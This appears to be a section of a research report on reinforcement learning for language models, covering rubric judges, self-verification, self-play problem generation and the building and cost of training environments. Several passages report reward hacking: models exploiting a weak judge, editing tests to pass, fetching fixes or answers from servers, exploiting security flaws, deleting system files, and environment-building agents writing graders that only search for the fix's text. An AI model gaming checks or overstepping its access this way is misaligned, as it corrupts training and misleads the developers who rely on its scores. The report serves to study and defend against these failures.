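The weak judge became less reliable as training went on. At the start of the medical run, all three leading models rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited. By the end, that share had risen to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The model being trained was learning which wrong answers the weak judge would accept. This is reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Training against a weak judge can raise the rate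 of false acceptances, which the worked example assumed was fixed.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that flattery, self-praise and sheer length also win undeserved credit.

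Training with a bad rubric can make answers worse overall, even when the judge is strong. After medical training with the strong judge, the three leading models chose the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also much longer, less accurate and less relevant. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

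In a medical example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a trained model's response to an emergency ran for 2,165 characters before advising the user to call 911. When a program simply adds up the criteria, an answer can miss the decision that matters and make up the points with advice nobody asked for. To address this, the paper groups the criteria into a few broad dimensions before combining them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead scores answers on a random part of the rubric each time, which makes it harder for a model to gain points by using a fixed template. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), ordinary programs check whatever they can, and a model judges only the rest. These changes should make reward hacking harder, but they can't supply a criterion that nobody thought to include.

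Developers can also train a model as a verifier, often on human ratings. Song and colleagues point out that this is expensive and may offer little guidance where models already outperform the people rating them. The Chinese model DeepSeekMath-V2 instead learned partly from the results of checking its own proofs.

In 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have made a large advance in verification that helped it reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in software engineering. Tests already cover much of that work, but a better verifier might help with qualities they miss, such as whether code is clean and easy to understand.

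### Agreement among a model's own answers

Without an answer key or rubric, a developer can treat the model's most common answer as correct. Suppose a problem has one tempting wrong answer. Taking the majority answer then raises accuracy only if the model is right more than half the time. If the model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 15 attempts will be right 79% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 21% of the time.

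He et al. show that when training rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer, a full update would multiply the odds of that answer by e^(1/β), whether it is right or wrong. Here β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. After enough rounds, the model always gives the answer it originally gave most often.

One study trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, treating the model's own majority answers as correct. At first, this worked as well as training on the true answers. Later, the model's answers agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell. The most stable settings only delayed this collapse to about 1,000 training steps. Some ways of rewarding the model's confidence instead of agreement also led to very short answers or repetitive text. A separate experiment trained the model on one problem at a time with a confidence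 reward, and its top answer switched between right and wrong for only 3 of 25 problems.

Training on 32 or 128 problems didn't cause a collapse, but training on 512 or more did. The model improved on other mathematics problems even when its majority answers to nearly all 32 training problems were wrong. It can't have learned correct solutions from that data, so at least some of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from giving its most likely answer more often on problems where that answer was already right.

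### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can also read its own attempts and judge each one. Song and colleagues measure how useful this is with the generation-verification gap:

gap = average score of accepted attempts − average score of all attempts

In the worked example, the gap is 49 percentage points on the easier problems and 7 on the harder ones. The relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement, is 61% on the easier problems and 7% on the harder ones.

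In the main experiments, models of different sizes made 128 attempts at each of several thousand mathematics problems. The smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own work. With the more reliable ways of asking for a judgment, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model judged another's attempts, stronger judges helped more. Any given judge helped less when the attempts came from a stronger model, probably because that model's errors were harder to spot.

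The gains were usually only a few points. For a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best single self-checking method raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and accepting only attempts that passed three different checks raised it by 3.7. The checks were all prompts to the same model, but their mistakes only partly overlapped.

A task that is easy to check in theory may still be too hard for a model to check. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, the same model was right in 9% of its attempts, and filtering raised that to 26%. But models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing, even though a short program could check a finished grid perfectly. Even the largest model gained less than one point on trivia questions, where thinking for longer doesn't help much if the model never learned the fact.

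In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and found that the models could recognise a right answer before they could produce it. Self-checking might therefore help with half-learned facts, but not with facts the model has learned well or has never seen. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Such a model would be poor at checking older text or another model's outdated answers.

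Repeating the process soon stops working. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap on school mathematics problems fell almost to zero after two or three rounds, for both large and small models. Once a model has learned to give answers that pass its own check, the check no longer separates good answers from bad. The models' answers also became less varied, and the models became less likely to get a problem right at least once in many attempts, possibly because they had rejected rare correct answers. Model collapse, covered in the last section, also begins with the loss of rare material. Part of the first round's apparent gain came from learning to write answers in the required format.

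He and colleagues had more success with Countdown puzzles. They rewarded two small Qwen models according to the models' own checks. The models briefly learned to produce wrong answers that their checks accepted, but then recovered and kept improving. The score of a version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The method probably worked because checking a sum is much simpler than finding one. With mathematics solutions, a small model may repeat the misunderstanding that produced the error when it judges the answer.

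### Does this training add new abilities?

Some researchers think reinforcement learning with verifiers only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They tested models on mathematics, code and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

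Training can be very useful and still lower a model's pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 1% of its attempts, which gives it a pass@256 of 92% on each. Training then raises its success rate to 80% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Its average success in a single attempt rises from 1% to 40%, but its average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%. Most users would prefer the trained model, even though it can no longer solve the second problem.

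In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found something similar when they controlled which methods a model knew. They taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both ways, then used reinforcement learning on longer puzzles. Models that knew one method levelled off at 50% to 60%, while models that knew both learned which to use on each puzzle and reached at least 95%. None invented a third method. Training made the methods they knew more reliable only when the new puzzles were harder than the old ones.

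Other experiments seem to show models gaining new abilities. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wrote puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so no model could have seen it before. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at every puzzle, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help because there was no success to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and it eventually solved them all.

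Several studies trace models' new abilities to combinations of old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that models acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by composing skills they already have. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and build expressions with new structures. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% when trained on single problems.

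*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It argues that models build new abilities by getting better at the individual steps. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. The model can now finish a task that was practically out of reach, although it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

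Combining skills doesn't always work, though. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and they almost never found a new kind of solution. Sun and colleagues' models did well on harder versions of familiar problems and on some combinations, but struggled when a problem needed a different approach. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes it as unsettled whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. It cites a finding that starting a Qwen model's answer with a word such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning, so some of that gain probably isn't a new ability.

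Cai and colleagues used a teacher's solutions to a small set of problems to get models past their original limits. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, and trained it on the teacher's worked solutions before returning to reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. A model may therefore need little new material to improve, but the most capable model has no teacher to supply it.

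Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems seems mostly to make existing skills more reliable. It can go further if the model gets partial credit or can build up from easier tasks, but there is little evidence so far that it produces entirely new methods. Most of these experiments used models with at most about 30 billion parameters. The leading labs train much larger models on far more tasks, so the limits could be quite different for those models.

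## How AI systems invent problems of the right difficulty

A fixed set of problems becomes less useful for training as a model improves. As the last section explained, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts get the same score. During training, the model gradually comes to solve more of the problems on every attempt, while it may keep failing the hardest ones every time. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new problems as well as reliable answers, and they increasingly use models to write the problems.

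### How hard a problem should be

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem and makes n independent attempts. All of them succeed with probability pⁿ, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the group contains both successes and failures is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, a group of 8 attempts will include both successes and failures about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 will about 73% of the time. A developer can therefore use harder problems by sampling more attempts at each.

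Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report thresholds in this range. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never passes may be impossible, so developers may want a person to solve it first without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the model can start to pass the hardest ones as it improves. The same interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%, probably because the model has little left to gain from it and a harder task would be a better use of the compute. The formula doesn't account for this cutoff, since at a 70% pass rate a group of 8 attempts still contains both passes and failures 94% of the time.

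The best pass rate may be near 50%. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work in which the amount a model can learn from a problem is at least proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. This lower bound is highest at 50%, where it is about 13 times as large as at 2%. A model could still learn more from a hard problem than the bound suggests.

### Where new problems come from

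The simplest method is to have a model rewrite existing problems, for instance by changing the numbers or adding a condition. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that these variants never differ much from the original problems. The model also has to work out the answer to each variant, and may get it wrong.

Working backwards from the answer avoids the second difficulty. For example, a program can easily differentiate a function and then give a model the result to integrate. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model writes an optimization problem together with code for it, and a mathematical solver computes the best value, so the model doesn't need to solve the problem itself.

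In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) have a model create problems by adding bugs to working code repositories. The model finds out how to run the tests, removes or changes some code, and weakens the tests so that they no longer reveal the bug. The same model, with a different prompt, then receives the broken repository and the tests that reveal the bug, and has to make all the tests pass. A solution must exist, because the original code worked. A program accepts a bug only if enough tests fail and every changed file contributes to the failure.

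When Wei and colleagues asked for a bug without saying what kind, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Bugs were more useful for training when the prompt told the model to remove large pieces of code or undo old changes recorded in the repository's history. The system also turns failed repairs into new problems, which resemble the mistakes programmers make while trying to fix something else.

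Documents can supply answers in subjects where no program can compute them. In Liu and colleagues' system, the model reads a passage, writes a question whose answer is in the passage, and later has to answer it without seeing the passage. Early in training, a passage about the solar system led to the question "What is the diameter of the Moon?" Much later, the same passage led to a question about an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. To answer it, the model had to use the sizes of the moon and star, along with the moon's distance, to calculate how far away the star was. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that use a search engine, with questions that can take several searches to answer. These methods still depend on the model reading its sources correctly.

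### Training a model to set problems

If the model that writes problems never learns to write harder ones, an improving solver will soon learn little from them. Researchers therefore often train this model, called the proposer, alongside the solver, and reward the proposer for writing problems at the edge of the solver's ability.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model for both roles. They gave it a single example to start from, a program that returns whatever input it receives. Each round then has four steps:

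1. The model sees some of its earlier problems and writes a different one, typically a short Python program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program twice. The problem is valid if the program works, uses no forbidden packages and gives the same output both times.
3. The model tries to work out a missing part of the problem, which can be the output, the input or the program itself.
4. Python checks the attempts, and the training program updates the model in both roles.

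The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − p, where p is the solver's measured pass rate, but nothing if p is 0 or 1. This seems to favour problems that the solver almost never gets right. But the system measures p from a limited number of attempts, and on a nearly impossible problem they will usually all fail. If the true pass rate is p, the proposer's average reward over n attempts is:

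(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 8 attempts, this is highest at a pass rate of about 26%. Making more attempts would shift the best reward towards harder problems.

This training raised the average score of a Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of coding and mathematics. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 human-chosen mathematics problems, scored 48.6. But that model started from the ordinary version of Qwen, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 from the same starting point. Problems written by the model therefore did about as well as human-written ones, and the choice of starting model mattered at least as much as the source of the problems. Zhao and colleagues found that training the proposer as well as the solver added only 1.4 points.

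R-Zero does without Python. Huang and colleagues made two copies of a base model, one to write ordinary mathematics questions and one to answer them, and trained them in turn. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 questions and the solver answers each of them ten times. The most common answer becomes the answer key. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the key. The proposer's reward is:

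1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

Here p is the share of answers that match the most common one, so the reward is highest when half of them do. The proposer loses some of this reward if its question resembles others in the same batch.

Three rounds of R-Zero raised the average score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9. Training on human-labelled problems gave an average of about 50.6. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human-labelled problems gave a score 2.35 points higher than the human-labelled problems alone, so the two kinds of data partly complement each other.

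The bug-making system gives stronger evidence that generated problems can be better than human-written ones. Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta, which gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The same model did worse throughout training when it was trained on human-written descriptions and tests from the same repositories. Both benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language and the generated problems didn't, so their advantage can't come from resembling the benchmarks more closely. Training only on bugs saved from earlier runs also worked less well than continuing to make new ones.

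It is less clear how precisely the proposer's reward has to target difficulty. In Liu and colleagues' document-based system, the average score was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's, and 44.9 with their own, which also peaks at a pass rate of 50%. But Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit from rewarding difficulty over simply rewarding valid bugs. They suspect that the proposer can learn little about what makes a bug hard to fix from a single noisy number. Their proposer and solver were also the same model, so the problems could change as the solver improved even without a reward for difficulty.

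### Wrong answers and invalid problems

R-Zero's answer keys became less accurate as its questions became harder. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check 200 questions from each round, treating its answers as correct. By this measure, 79% of the keys were right after the first round and 63% after the third. The reward makes this worse because it is highest for questions that divide the solver's answers, and the solver's most common answer, which serves as the key, is least reliable on those questions.

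Performance then fell sharply in the fourth round. A model with 0.6 billion parameters had already peaked after the first. Wrong answer keys can't fully explain these declines. In a separate check using Gemini, the smallest model started to decline when 71% of its keys were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with only 49% right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may also have undergone a form of model collapse, losing variety or reinforcing their own biases.

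In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that filtering out invalid problems mattered more than the choice of reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the output of Python programs it had written itself. When they trained only on programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from 14% to around 70%. Without this filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried.

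Access to the correct outputs didn't prevent the collapse, because the training set filled up with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering. With the filter, the solver reached 67% even when its only reward was for agreeing with its other answers. Rewarding agreement without a filter can be dangerous, because a model can most easily settle on a shared answer when the problem is ambiguous. Accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20% of the bad programs, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%.

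A strict filter kept training stable, but the model learned quickly for only about 160 steps. It then learned more slowly while it reused old problems, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. By then, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the training set, mainly because so few were of suitable difficulty. In another run, Pu and colleagues relaxed the filter after 150 steps to let in 5% of the invalid programs. By step 500, that run's accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% for the run that kept the strict filter.

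### Repetition and needless complexity

Proposers also tend to keep writing the same kinds of problems. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty for similar questions, R-Zero's average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the variety of a proposer's questions stagnates early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving. In the same paper, blocking a random part of the proposer's vocabulary, which makes it harder to reuse the same phrases, improved the results of models with 8 billion parameters by 4.4 points on average.

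Fresh source material helps too. Liu and colleagues' system scored 43.9% with access to 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects, and 40.7% without them. The mathematics documents alone gave the best mathematics scores, and the general ones gave the best scores on other reasoning tests, so the sources largely determined what the model got better at.

A proposer can also make a problem hard without making it useful. A model would often fail to multiply two 12-digit numbers without writing out the steps, and a program could easily check its answers, but the exercise would teach the model little about mathematics. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a long training run with the proof checker Lean. The run started with 3,323 theorems and a 7-billion-parameter model that specialises in proofs. For each theorem that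 the solver hadn't yet proved, a proposer wrote a related but easier one.

When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's pass rate, its theorems became long and convoluted. More than 80% eventually had conclusions that joined several alternatives with "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver got more problems of suitable difficulty, but they helped it less in proving the original theorems.

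Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third role, the Guide, which scored each new theorem for clarity and relevance to the unsolved theorem. They multiplied this score by the reward for difficulty, so a convoluted theorem earned little even if its pass rate was ideal. With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the originals.

After 200 rounds, the system had proved more of the original theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family could prove in four attempts each. This comparison favors the smaller model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. Bailey and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that their method would eventually solve 7% more theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems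 that the ordinary run never solved, though with twice as many attempts in total.

The Guide accounts for only a small part of this gain. The estimated limit was 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Basing each new problem on an unsolved theorem seems to matter more, because a proposer with neither feature did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the proposer also helped, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems an untrained proposer wrote.

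Improvement can also stop when the solver's attempts become too alike. Under one common training method, this led the solver to pass most problems either every time or never, so the proposer earned almost no reward and couldn't learn. Bailey and colleagues avoided this with a method that trains only on correct proofs of problems with a pass rate of 50% or less.

*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to reward usefulness more directly, because a solver can learn more from some problems than from others that are equally hard. It compares the change that training on a proposed problem would make to the solver's weights with the change that would improve performance on a small set of reference problems. The proposer gets a higher reward when the two changes point in similar directions. This reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics compared with Absolute Zero's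 reward. In Lean, it matched the results of 150 rounds with a difficulty reward while using 40% fewer GPU-hours.

The table shows how long improvement lasted in four of these experiments.

| Experiment | Source of answers | Parameters | How long the model improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The solver's most common answer | 4 billion | 3 rounds, then a sharp decline |
| Pu and colleagues, strict filter | Python | 4 billion | About 440 steps |
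| Liu and colleagues | Documents | 4 billion | Throughout a run of 640 steps |
| Bailey and colleagues | Lean | 7 billion | Throughout a run of 200 rounds |

The rounds aren't equivalent, since each R-Zero round has only 15 training steps for the solver, while each round in Bailey and colleagues' system includes attempts at all 3,323 theorems. Still, the two systems that kept improving drew on outside documents or unsolved theorems throughout. Larger models may also improve for longer. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, smaller models levelled off while one with 3 billion parameters was still improving after five rounds.

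### What people still provide

"Zero data" means that a system starts without human-written training problems. Its base model has still learned from a huge amount of human text, and Absolute Zero's results depended heavily on which base model it used. Wei and colleagues argue that a person with only a Python interpreter might master every detail of the language but wouldn't learn what real software projects contain, so their own system starts from existing repositories. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) instead shows the proposer a few human-written examples to keep its problems from drifting.

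People also provide the programs that check the work. Python and Lean existed long before these experiments. Wei and colleagues wrote the rules that decide whether a bug is valid, though the model writes its own scripts for running the tests. Lean makes the proposer's job unusually easy, because it can check a proof of any theorem the proposer states. Bailey and colleagues point out that in robotics, for example, the proposer would also have to supply a simulated world and a way to score what happens in it.

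People also decide what is worth learning. Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's instructions during a long trial run by reading the generated theorems, looking for flaws and telling the Guide to penalise them. They expect a fixed Guide to be inadequate for the hardest problems, because the kind of problem that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to recognise problems that soon lead to a proof of the target theorem, but someone would still have to choose the targets. The Gradient's *Software²* predicts that AI research will shift its focus to "learning what data to learn from", but so far these systems have learned which problems help them reach goals that people chose.

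## How reinforcement-learning environments are built and how much AI can build

Training a model on mathematics problems requires little more than questions and a way to check the answers. Training it to fix software or fill in a tax return also requires an environment for it to work in. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies that had emerged to sell these environments.

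### The parts of an environment

Barber and Denain describe an environment as the actions a model can take, plus everything that determines what those actions do. Developers often deliver it as a container, a package of files and programs that runs the same way on any machine. Each task adds a starting state, a written instruction and a grader.

In one example, the environment is a copy of Excel. The model starts with a sheet of raw data and has to make a pivot table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. A copied application like this may support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment often has only one task, because setting up a repository (a project's code and its recorded history) is fairly cheap.

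Reinforcement learning needs many attempts from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents (models that act by running commands or clicking) identical copies of a repository, but can't send them all through Amazon's real checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. A June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, suggests that this is one reason models have been slower to learn to use websites than to write code, although the results are easy to check in both cases. Laboratory experiments are even harder to repeat at this scale. Kourabi and Patel note that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, or in many cases days.

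### From a code change to a training task

Suppose a calendar program puts meetings on the wrong day when the clocks change. A user reports the problem, and a programmer fixes it and adds a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes how agents turn changes like this into training tasks:

1. An agent takes the repository as it stood before the fix, works out what other software the project needs, and installs it in a container.
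2. The agent writes a grader that runs the relevant tests. The grader must reject the old code and accept the fixed code, and tests that passed before must still pass.
3. Other models check that the task description is clear and doesn't give away the solution. They rewrite descriptions that they can repair, and the developer drops the rest.
4. The developer deletes the project's later history and any other files that could reveal the fix.
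5. A reference model attempts the task, and the developer removes it if the model solves it reliably.

During training, the model attempts the task several times. In Reflection's run, which covered many kinds of task, the median attempt took about 12 minutes, and about 2% of attempts took more than an hour. For software tasks, the system copies each proposed fix into a separate container and runs the tests there. It then compares the attempts' scores, as described earlier, and uses the result to adjust the model's weights.

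A grader that fails the old code and passes the fixed code can still misjudge other solutions. The hidden tests might require a function name that the description never mentions, so they would reject good solutions. Or they might test only one date, so a program that handles only that date would pass. Reflection used one agent to look for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject and another to look for wrong solutions that they would accept.

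Few code changes become usable tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection that started with 450,000 proposed changes and ended with 21,336 tasks, less than 5%. Many changes have no tests or no clear description of the problem. Suitable code is valuable, and Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers have acquired failed start-ups just to get their private code.

### What tasks cost

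Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. A $300,000 copy that supports 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as a shared licence.

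Total spending on environments is harder to establish. The often-quoted figure of over $1 billion is what Anthropic had discussed spending over the following year, according to a 2025 news report, not what it actually spent. For comparison, OpenAI's projected research computing bill for 2026 was about $19 billion. Demand has grown since the 2025 report. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that a product head at Scale AI said in February 2026 that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. In November, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs were spending about $500 million a year with American data firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this figure covers all kinds of data,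 with no separate figure for environments.

The price of a task is only part of its cost, because the developer also pays for the attempts. Mechanize, a company that sells coding environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task. The full cost of each useful task is then:

cost per useful task = (price + compute) / share of tasks that are useful

Suppose each task costs about $2,400 on top of its purchase price, whether or not it proves useful. If one supplier charges $500 per task and 70% of its tasks are useful, each useful task costs about $4,140 in total. If another charges $1,000 and 95% are useful, each useful task costs about $3,580, so the second supplier is cheaper overall despite charging twice as much.

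This conclusion depends on the compute figure, and Mechanize stands to gain from a high one. Ryan Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that compute would cost between $10 and $1,000 for a hard software task. Reflection used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks to train on nearly a million tasks, or about 7 chip-hours per task. Even at $10 per chip-hour, that is only $70 per task. Many of the tasks were short mathematics questions, so the software tasks must have cost more than the average. But if compute cost $70 per task, the cheaper supplier would be the better value, at about $810 per useful task compared with $1,130.

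The formula also counts a bad task as useless but harmless. That is about right for an impossible task, which the developer can drop after a few tries. A task that rewards the wrong behaviour can do more damage, because the model learns that behaviour.

### Reward hacking and quality control

Training favours whatever the grader accepts. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard programming task. Seven are honest and fail, while the eighth edits the test files so that the tests always pass. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, the cheating attempt gets a value of about 2.65 and each honest one about −0.38. The model becomes more likely to cheat on the next task, even if it cheated only by chance.

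Hard tasks are especially vulnerable to tricks that earn reward without solving the task. If a model solves a task in 1% of its attempts and uses a trick in another 1%, half of its rewarded attempts are tricks. On an easier task that it solves half the time, the same trick would make up only about 2% of rewarded attempts.

Models have found many such tricks, including looking up a later version of the project that already contained the fix. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes agents that exploited recently disclosed security flaws during training or obtained answers from the servers that supply software packages. Other agents deleted essential system files and crashed their own environments.

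Developers can block known tricks by restricting the model's internet access and keeping the grader out of its reach. Reflection also had a second model inspect passing solutions to software and command-line tasks, and gave no credit for those the second model judged to be cheating. The company had to keep updating this judge's instructions during the training run as the model being trained found new tricks.

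People in the industry told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was their most important test of quality, and that maintaining quality was the hardest part of producing more tasks. Finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work, including whether they had secretly used a language model. One founder said this limited the company's revenue. Buyers also struggle to judge quality before they buy. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* says Chinese labs have reportedly bought exactly the same products as American labs because they knew those products worked.

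More checking catches more bad tasks but also throws away more good ones. In Reflection's stricter review of software tasks, three separate model calls judge each criterion, and one valid objection rejects the task. If each call catches 60% of flawed tasks and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, the three calls together catch 94% of the flawed tasks but lose 27% of the sound ones. That loss matters much less if an AI system can produce another candidate for a few cents than if a company paid an expert $1,000 for each task.

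### Having AI build the environments

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost of building environments. They set up one working copy of each of 128 Python projects and added hundreds of bugs to it, instead of setting up a new environment for every old code change. An agent installed each project and ran its tests. Language models then wrote faulty code or undid past improvements, and ordinary programs made simpler changes, such as removing a loop. About half of the candidate bugs broke at least one test that had previously passed, and the team kept those.

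This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360, or less than 3 cents each, although that price included written descriptions of only 10,000 bugs. People spent about 20 hours checking the agent's installation instructions, which took about seven minutes per project, and writing small programs to read the test results.

Some of these synthetic bugs were more useful than others. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on solutions to each type and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues mentioned earlier. It scored 9.2% after training on bugs that a model had made by undoing real improvements, and 5.7% after training on bugs that a model had been told to add. In a later comparison, *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) found that SWE-smith was slightly less useful than SWE-Gym, a much smaller collection of real issues. But generated bugs led to better results than human-written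 tasks in Wei and colleagues' experiment in the last section, where the model being trained kept producing new bugs and learned from its own attempts to fix them. Synthetic bugs may therefore be less useful as a fixed collection.

Agents can also build environments that have nothing to do with software projects. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the example of planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, where the budget for meals depends on the price of the hotel. To create tasks of this type, an agent:

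1. collects relevant data, such as hotels and attractions, and puts it in a database;
2. writes the tools that the model will use, such as one that lists all the hotels in a city;
3. writes a simple task, a program that solves it using those tools, and another program that checks the solution;
4. makes the task harder step by step, revising the programs and adding tools as needed.

Checking a finished itinerary is easy, but finding one that meets all the requirements is hard. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded on 12% of first attempts and GPT-5 on 62%. This approach works for tasks whose requirements a short program can check, which excludes much of what a travel agent or an accountant does.

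By early 2026, agents were building environments from real code changes on a much larger scale. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, started with 33.3 million proposed changes and used simple rules to narrow them down to about a million. Their agent turned 75.9% of these into environments. Adding some changes that had no linked problem report brought the total to 807,693 tasks from about 53,000 repositories. Other Chinese projects worked on a smaller scale. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 environments, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 100,000, after better tools raised its agents' success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%.

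The agents that build environments also cheat. In Chen and colleagues' project, some wrote graders that searched the source code for the text of the fix without running the program. Such a grader accepts the fixed code and rejects the old code, so it passes the basic check. When Claude Opus 4.5 built the environments, 85.0% of its attempts appeared to succeed, but only 77.8% did so without this trick, so about one in twelve of its apparent successes relied on it. Chen and colleagues had another model look for the trick while the agent was still working, so the agent could try again.

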